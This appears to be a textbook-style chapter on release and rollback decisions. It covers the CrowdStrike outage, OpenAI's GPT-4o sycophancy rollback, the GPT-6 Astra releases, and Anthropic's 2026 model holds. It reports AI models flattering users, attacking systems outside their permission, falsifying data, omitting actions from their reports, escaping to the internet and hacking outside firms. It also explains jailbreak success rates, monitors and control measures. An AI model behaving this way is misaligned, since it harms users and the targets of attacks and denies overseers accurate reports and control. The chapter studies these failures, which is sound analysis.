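A rollback returns users to the previous version of the software, which is usually quicker than finding and repairing the fault. In Google's example of a release that cannot be rolled back, engineers have to find the defect, write a fix and release it while users continue to get errors. A company can also roll back an AI model that it runs on its own servers.

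Rolling back a release becomes harder with time. In Tipton and Bramley's case of the mistaken cause, the developers can't practically return to the old version because two weeks of daily releases have built on the faulty one. An older version may also be unable to read data saved by a newer one. Google recommends small, frequent releases partly because each one is easier to reverse.

After a rollback, developers can rush out a fix or wait for the next scheduled release. Roth says that teams that rush deliver new features no faster than teams that wait, and that they have to roll back many more bad releases.

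### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike sells software called Falcon that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. The part installed on each computer, the sensor, runs partly in the **kernel**, the core of the operating system. This lets it detect and block activity that ordinary programs can't, but a serious error there can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company updates Falcon in two ways. It occasionally releases a new version of the sensor, which goes through extensive testing and certification in a program run by Microsoft. Between releases, it sends out content files to respond quickly to new attacks. These files contain settings rather than program code, and they specify what suspicious behavior the existing sensor should look for.

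In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information that a content file could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mistake went unnoticed for five months because CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and the first files it sent to customers all used a wildcard for the twenty-first item. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read that item. The first files worked normally, but neither they nor the tests used the part of the software that contained the fault, so their success provided almost no information about it.

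On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that did examine the twenty-first item. The company's checking program had approved the file because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 items. When the sensor tried to read the missing item, it went past the end of the list into memory it should not have read. The sensor had no check to prevent this, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for these files. It also hadn't run the new file on a test computer with a working sensor. Doing so would probably have revealed the fault at once. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows computers were affected. Airlines canceled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

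### Why withdrawing the file wasn't enough

CrowdStrike withdrew the file the same day, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many that had received it crashed every time they restarted. Windows loads CrowdStrike's driver early in startup so that it can catch attacks that begin before other programs are running. The sensor therefore read the faulty file and crashed the computer again, often before it could connect to the internet and download a good one. Technicians had to start many of the machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

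CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the update. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete after ten days. Both percentages include computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among affected machines must have been lower. A computer that stayed down for five days lost 7,200 minutes, nearly 180 times the four-week error budget of a service with a 99.9% availability target.

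In Okumoto and Goel's model, every fault costs the same to fix after release, but some faults in CrowdStrike's content files were much harder to fix than others. If a file raised too many false alarms, the company could fix the problem within minutes by sending another file. If a file crashed the computer, the computer could no longer receive a corrected file, and customers had to repair their machines one at a time. Because a file could cause such a crash, CrowdStrike needed a much slower release process than false alarms alone would have required.

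CrowdStrike had a reason to move quickly, because a staged rollout leaves the last customers without protection against new attacks until the update reaches them. But the first stage can be very short. This fault crashed a computer the next time Windows notified the sensor of communication between programs, so a few minutes on a few thousand machines would almost certainly have revealed it. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. Only an attack already under way could justify skipping that stage, and even then a test on the company's own computers would have been worth the time.

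### Changes since the failure

CrowdStrike corrected the specific fault in several places. By 27 July it had added a check that verifies the number of inputs when engineers build the sensor, and another that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the input list. It also changed the sensor to supply all 21 inputs, and planned to release that correction for older versions by 9 August. Either the second check or the change to 21 inputs would have prevented the July crash on its own.

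The changes to the release process matter more for future faults, which will probably differ from this one. CrowdStrike now tests every new set of detection rules before release and sends it out in stages, checking how computers respond after each stage. It can reverse the release if they start to crash. Customers can choose when and where to accept the files, so a hospital can update its less critical machines first. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its whole quality process.

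In November 2024, Microsoft said it would require security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also began developing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where a similar error should crash only the product. In June 2025, it said it would soon give partners an early version to test. CrowdStrike said in its root-cause report that Windows still needed considerable work before security products could work without kernel drivers.

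Another Microsoft feature, Quick Machine Recovery, lets a computer that can't start enter a recovery mode, connect to the internet and download a repair without a visit from a technician. This would have helped many of CrowdStrike's customers in July 2024, although engineers would first have had to identify the fault and prepare the repair.

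## Three release decisions at OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, runs its AI models on its own computers, so it can replace a bad version within a day or so. It did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. But replacing a model doesn't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with its help. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems on its own. It delayed parts of the work to strengthen its safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September and withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month.

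### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains an update. Engineers show an existing model examples of good answers. The model then answers many prompts, and the engineers score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several **reward signals**, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

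The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of its users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The FDA asks makers of medical AI to assess planned changes in combination because changes can interact in this way.

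Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on the new version, had experienced staff try it, and checked it for dangerous answers. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

None of these tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, so a model could pass them and still encourage a well-meaning person's bad idea. The A/B test had a deeper flaw, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just added to the training. If people rate flattery highly, training on ratings produces more flattery, and a trial based on ratings then shows an improvement. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident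 in the wrong conclusion. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes the general problem as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who judge it, so its answers look better without being better.

### The testers' unease

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new version "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of the testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considers that decision the biggest mistake in the launch.

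The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that strange models are common during development and can be very hard to diagnose, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check. Suppose 1 update in 10 has a serious behavior problem, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An uneasy report would then raise the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 25%, so if OpenAI canceled every update that made its testers uneasy, three out of four canceled updates would have been good.

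But OpenAI could have delayed the update instead of canceling it or releasing it at once. A 25% chance of a serious problem would justify spending a few days finding out what was bothering the testers. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, so they could have tested for it directly.

### The rollback and the new rule

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

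VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI said that the model had validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had led even one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision, 5,000 people would have done so, and the rollback couldn't have reversed their decisions.

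A slower staged rollout might have reduced the number of people affected, but only if OpenAI had been checking for the right problem. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An encouraging answer can please someone today and turn out to be bad advice a week later, so a brief trial based on ratings would miss the problem however many people took part.

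In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems, including flattery, deception, unreliability and personality problems, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B test results are good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

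This acceptance criterion has no pass mark, which may be unavoidable because nobody has a reliable scale for how flattering a model is. But OpenAI didn't say how strong the testers' doubts have to be, or who may overrule them. The rule therefore depends on whether managers are willing to delay a popular update when the evidence against it is vague.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI already had a more formal process for its most dangerous models. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers abilities that could contribute to severe harm. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

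In each area, OpenAI classes a sufficiently capable model as High or Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because such a model could do damage from inside the company. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

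For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working exploits for them, including the most severe kind. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level to work out further safeguards. This is much like a withdrawal trigger, but it depends on what a model can do, so the company can pause before anyone is harmed.

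### From a possible Critical model to a release

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical and pauses some of the work on it |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It classes Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
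| 3 September | It begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | It pauses training again after a research model reaches the internet |
| 28 September | It withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumes training |
| 17 November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI treated an uncertain result about Astra as a reason to act. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company hadn't shown that the model was Critical, but it immediately paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. In March 2019, by contrast, the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying while it waited for evidence that the aircraft was dangerous.

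The pause was partial. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a slowdown until safeguards were in place. Work that met the new requirements could continue. This is reasonable if the danger comes from weak containment, but a lot depends on whether the requirements are good enough.

The two-week pause had begun earlier, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It covered reinforcement learning, the scoring stage of training, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Fortune reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it has also named the incident as one of the two developments behind the slowdown.

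OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new controls. Models that run code must run it in more isolated environments, and a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Automated monitors examine a model's actions and its reasoning about them, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

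By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The company classed Astra as Critical and said in the same announcement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Two days separated the classification from the release, but work on the safeguards had begun several weeks earlier.

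### What an 8.5% miss rate means

OpenAI had to protect against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking unauthorized actions. For the first risk, it tested the model with **jailbreaks**, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model classed as High.

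Astra therefore missed 8.5% of them, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.085, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.915^n, which exceeds 50% after eight attempts. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a hypothetical second safeguard that blocks 90% of the harmful answers the model would otherwise give.

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra with a second safeguard |
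|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% | 8% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99% | 35% |

Refusals alone would therefore delay a persistent attacker but not stop them. Other safeguards can reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds, as in the last column, or limit the number of attempts. OpenAI uses automated classifiers to block harmful requests, and it looks for abuse afterwards and acts against those responsible. If it cut an attacker off after five attempts instead of 50, the chance of success in the last column would fall from 35% to 4%. Cutting attackers off works less well against those who can open new accounts.

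The independence assumption is doubtful. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the table shows, while one who repeats the same failed prompt will succeed less often. Attackers can also share prompts that work. A disguise that gets a request past the model may get it past the classifier too, so the combined protection could be weaker than the last column shows. Butler and Finelli had the same worry about running two separately written programs side by side.

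The test was unusually hard. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the release, says that the company's jailbreak tests bypass the safeguards it uses in the public service, so they measure only one layer of protection. It also says that attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed set of tests to beat earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores. So 8.5% isn't the share of real harmful requests that succeed, and the gap between the two models may overstate Astra's advantage against new attacks.

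### Did Astra stay within its limits?

For the second risk, OpenAI built a test from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text by breaking into a designated target. The testers put a second copy in a nearby system that was easier to break into but that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. (OpenAI gives Sol's rate as 55.4% in the system card and 48% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.) Astra still solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases.

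The improvement is clear in this test, but OpenAI acknowledges that it covers only two planted systems in very difficult exercises, so it is limited evidence about other situations. Another test in the system card was less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises with internet access that appeared to be accidental. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

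Explicit limits clearly help, but people often forget to state them in ordinary work. The institute cautions that Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and sometimes pointed out mistakes in it. The results overstate the danger if the model attacked only targets it correctly believed to be fake, but they may understate it if the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

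Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that low rates of misbehavior in them were not substantial evidence about Astra's behavior either way.

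OpenAI also tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on more ordinary work, using 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. Each model redid the last step of every task in a simulation, and OpenAI counted serious violations, such as deleting data without permission. Astra had 34 and Sol had 73, a reduction of 53%. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 30% to 70%. Astra fairly clearly commits fewer serious violations than Sol, at least on the kind of work that OpenAI's staff do.

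### The conditions on the release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with several restrictions:

- The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got those functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a more cautious version of the model, which refuses a wider range of cyber requests.
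- Monitors check the model's work whenever it uses tools and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. For companies that connect to the model through their own software, the task simply stops.
- The first release went to a limited set of organizations. ChatGPT's paying subscribers were to get access over the following days.

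OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A monitor for rare misbehavior will almost always have this problem. If all 34 serious violations in the simulation were real, a monitor that caught every one but wrongly stopped 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks would stop about 54 harmless tasks, so most of its interventions would be mistakes. OpenAI accepted these interruptions and said it would adjust the safeguards later to reduce unnecessary ones.

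OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside critics questioned how much OpenAI could conclude from its tests. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that several of the company's claims about Astra's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) are unjustified. It also suggests that some of the better behavior could be a warning sign. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to acknowledge that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

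### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update to GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

These two weaknesses are worse together. If a model's report includes an action that exceeded its permission, the user can often reverse the action and report the problem, but if the report omits it, the user may never find out, and OpenAI loses some of the information it needs to correct the model. California's regulator had a similar problem when it could no longer trust Cruise's account of a crash.

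Users also lost fairly little when OpenAI withheld the update, because they still had GPT-6 Astra. The same is true when a maker of medical software holds back an update that fails its test.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, and never released it. On 17 November, 50 days after that decision, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

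The two decisions may be consistent. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than the withheld GPT-6.1, although OpenAI's published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1. Omitting an obstacle may also be less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 left out. But without a stated limit for honest reporting, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or OpenAI had become more willing to accept the problem.

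Mowshowitz also thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become less informative and the dangers to grow as models improve. OpenAI did tighten some conditions for GPT-6.2 Astra. At launch, it planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group of separately approved users. It also adjusted what both new models refuse after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

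### The September pause

While OpenAI was deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra, its training was on hold for a different reason. On 20 September a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model was supposed to be training without internet access but reached another company's chatbot.

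OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these included previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own systems. The company fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

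The September incident counts against OpenAI's judgment in August. The company had restarted its largest training run on 28 August because it thought its new security requirements were in place, and a model found a way out about three weeks later. Waymo made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it resumed freeway trips after a fix that turned out to be inadequate. In OpenAI's defense, the company said it had contained the incident, and its agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have evaded the monitors.

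NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, in addition to those found by the company's own agents. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Much of the risk from a capable model therefore arises before anyone decides whether to release it.

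### A safety case before training

OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that its models behave as intended. It could present such evidence in a safety case written before each large training run. Engineers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to rely on the behavior of smaller or earlier models, the strength of the containment, and the ability of monitors and staff to stop the run in time.

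OpenAI followed much of this reasoning in August, when it kept its largest run on hold and used smaller runs to study model behavior and check its safeguards. A written safety case would make the reasoning easier to examine. OpenAI could also use it to specify which results would oblige the company to stop, such as a model reaching the internet or a monitor failing to detect a planted violation.

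But a safety case for the run that OpenAI restarted in August would probably have described the containment as adequate. The agents that searched for weaknesses in September would have been more useful than a safety case if they had searched a month earlier. A safety case written before training is therefore likely to help only if someone has tried hard to break the safeguards it describes, preferably someone who doesn't gain from starting the run on time.

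### Comparing the decisions

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main warning before release | Testers' unease | Critical cyber ability | Weaknesses in respecting permission and reporting work |
| Decision | Release to everyone | Release with restrictions | Withhold |
| What users would otherwise have | The previous GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| What a rollback could do | End the flattery, but not reverse decisions people had made | Prevent further misuse, but not reverse an attack | Not needed |

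OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because it trusted favorable measurements more than a vague warning. After rolling that update back in 2025, it promised to withhold models over how they behaved, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. We can't tell whether the promise caused the later decision, because by September 2026 the company was also under far more scrutiny and the consequences of an AI agent exceeding its permission had become much more obvious.

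The decision to release GPT-6 Astra is the hardest of the three to assess. The case for delay was stronger than for GPT-4o, because a cyberattack can do lasting damage before anyone reverses the release. But the benefits of release were also larger, because a model that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. OpenAI tried to get most of those benefits by limiting the model's advanced cyber functions to users it had approved. This restriction deals better with misuse by unapproved users than with unauthorized actions by the model, which could happen during any user's ordinary work.

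Competition makes every delay more expensive for OpenAI. Bloomberg describes the company as competing intensely with Anthropic for business customers, although Anthropic also held back releases in 2026. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, it delayed one model and abandoned the planned release of another. According to Fortune, the company cites the two-week pause as evidence that it is pacing its development.

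No regulator had to approve any of these releases. OpenAI defined the levels, ran most of the tests and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. Outside organizations tested Astra, but they had no power to stop the release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The rewrite comes just as OpenAI's models reach the levels that carry the strictest duties.

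OpenAI has good reasons to revise the framework. It wrote the first version well before models had abilities like Astra's. The company says the new version will cover training and release together, and that it intends to involve outside organizations. But a company that rewrites its limits as it reaches them could also loosen them, as a Google team can loosen a reliability target it keeps missing. The new framework will be easier to trust if OpenAI publishes specific limits for behavior such as honest reporting before it tests the next model against them.

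## Limited access first, and a hold on new releases: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic, a close competitor of OpenAI, rewrote its safety rules in February 2026 and dropped a promise to stop development whenever its safeguards fell short. It still kept a powerful model called Claude Mythos from the public for months, and in November it said it was holding back new general releases. Anthropic chose both delays, but in June a US government order led it to take two models offline for 18 days.

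### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the central pledge was that the company wouldn't release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic also promised to pause training if it couldn't produce those safeguards in time. In May 2025, it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections that the policy set for that level.

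Rules like this began as rough drafts. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, compares them to the first version of a product. He argues that the science of AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should adopt imperfect rules early and keep revising them.

Under the February 2026 revision, according to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that month that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. In place of the old pledge, it promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of its safety work.

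Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". The headline was premature, but the critics had identified a real loss. A pause used to depend on the model and its safeguards, but now it also depends on how Anthropic judges its rivals. The rule is therefore weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to hurry.

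### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's main worry about Mythos was its hacking ability. The company reported that a preview version had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers' models to match the preview soon. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

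| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic begins holding Mythos back |
| 7 April | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview for defensive work |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release, and selected partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after a government order |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations |
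| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 goes on general release, and Mythos 5.1 stays limited to vetted partners |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come out |

The April program, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) notes that Fortune revealed in March that Anthropic was testing the model.

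A canary release to a small share of ordinary users limits accidents but does much less to prevent deliberate misuse. If a service has 200 million users and 1 in 100,000 wants to attack someone, a random 1% of users still includes about 20 attackers, and one may be enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic instead chose users based on what they would do with the model, so that those users could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

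By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding a flaw makes users safer only once someone has written a fix and they have installed it. The limits on access also have to hold, and Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

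Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. With Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for dangerous requests. When they block a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in under three months. In the last month, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous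 abilities.

Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks for the safeguards, and perhaps eventually a universal one. It therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. As a result, honest users lose some useful answers and some privacy.

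### Eighteen days offline

On 10 June Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 June Anthropic received an export control order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

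The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

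If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The order was also poorly matched to the problem, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it and the order would have left every American user with access.

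Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the order was withdrawn on 30 June, 18 days after it was issued. Access returned the next day.

Anthropic and the government had not agreed on what would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all of the industry's new releases. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak's score would depend on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone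 can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure. The scale could become a useful basis for withdrawing models if the companies and the government also agree on a threshold score.

### What Anthropic is holding back

Amodei disclosed several delays on 30 November in an essay that followed a September call to slow the industry. The delays affect different models and end in different ways.

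| Measure | Applies to | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on general release | New frontier models | Anthropic judges its misuse classifiers good enough |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model | Anthropic has tested it further and strengthened its monitoring |
| Delay to pretraining | The next model | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and safety work, in January at the earliest |
| Wait before capability research | Each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days have passed since training |

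*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back "some model launches", because its misuse classifiers didn't yet meet the standard that more capable models need. In that passage, he didn't name the models, say when the hold began, or give a score the classifiers must reach.

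Fable 5.2 had come out only three weeks earlier. Either the hold began after 9 November, or Anthropic considered the classifiers good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for a stronger model. Amodei's reference to "more capable models" fits the second explanation better but does not rule out the first. The hold applies only to the general release of new models. Existing models remain in use, and Anthropic could still give a new model to approved users, as it did with Mythos Preview.

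The six-week delay applies to **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Johnson's article conflates this delay with the release hold. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

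Security has to come early because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic cannot roll back the stolen copy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is moving more than 100 others.

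### Why internal use is a release decision

A developer's own staff usually get a new model well before customers do. Staff are fewer and easier to identify than the public, so deliberate misuse is less likely. But the model may work with confidential code and powerful computers, sometimes before the company has finished its safeguards.

Models have already done harm at this stage. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organizations. Google reported that Gemini had done the same to three companies during a test, and Meta's Muse hacked one company. A safety check just before a model goes on sale would have come too late for these victims.

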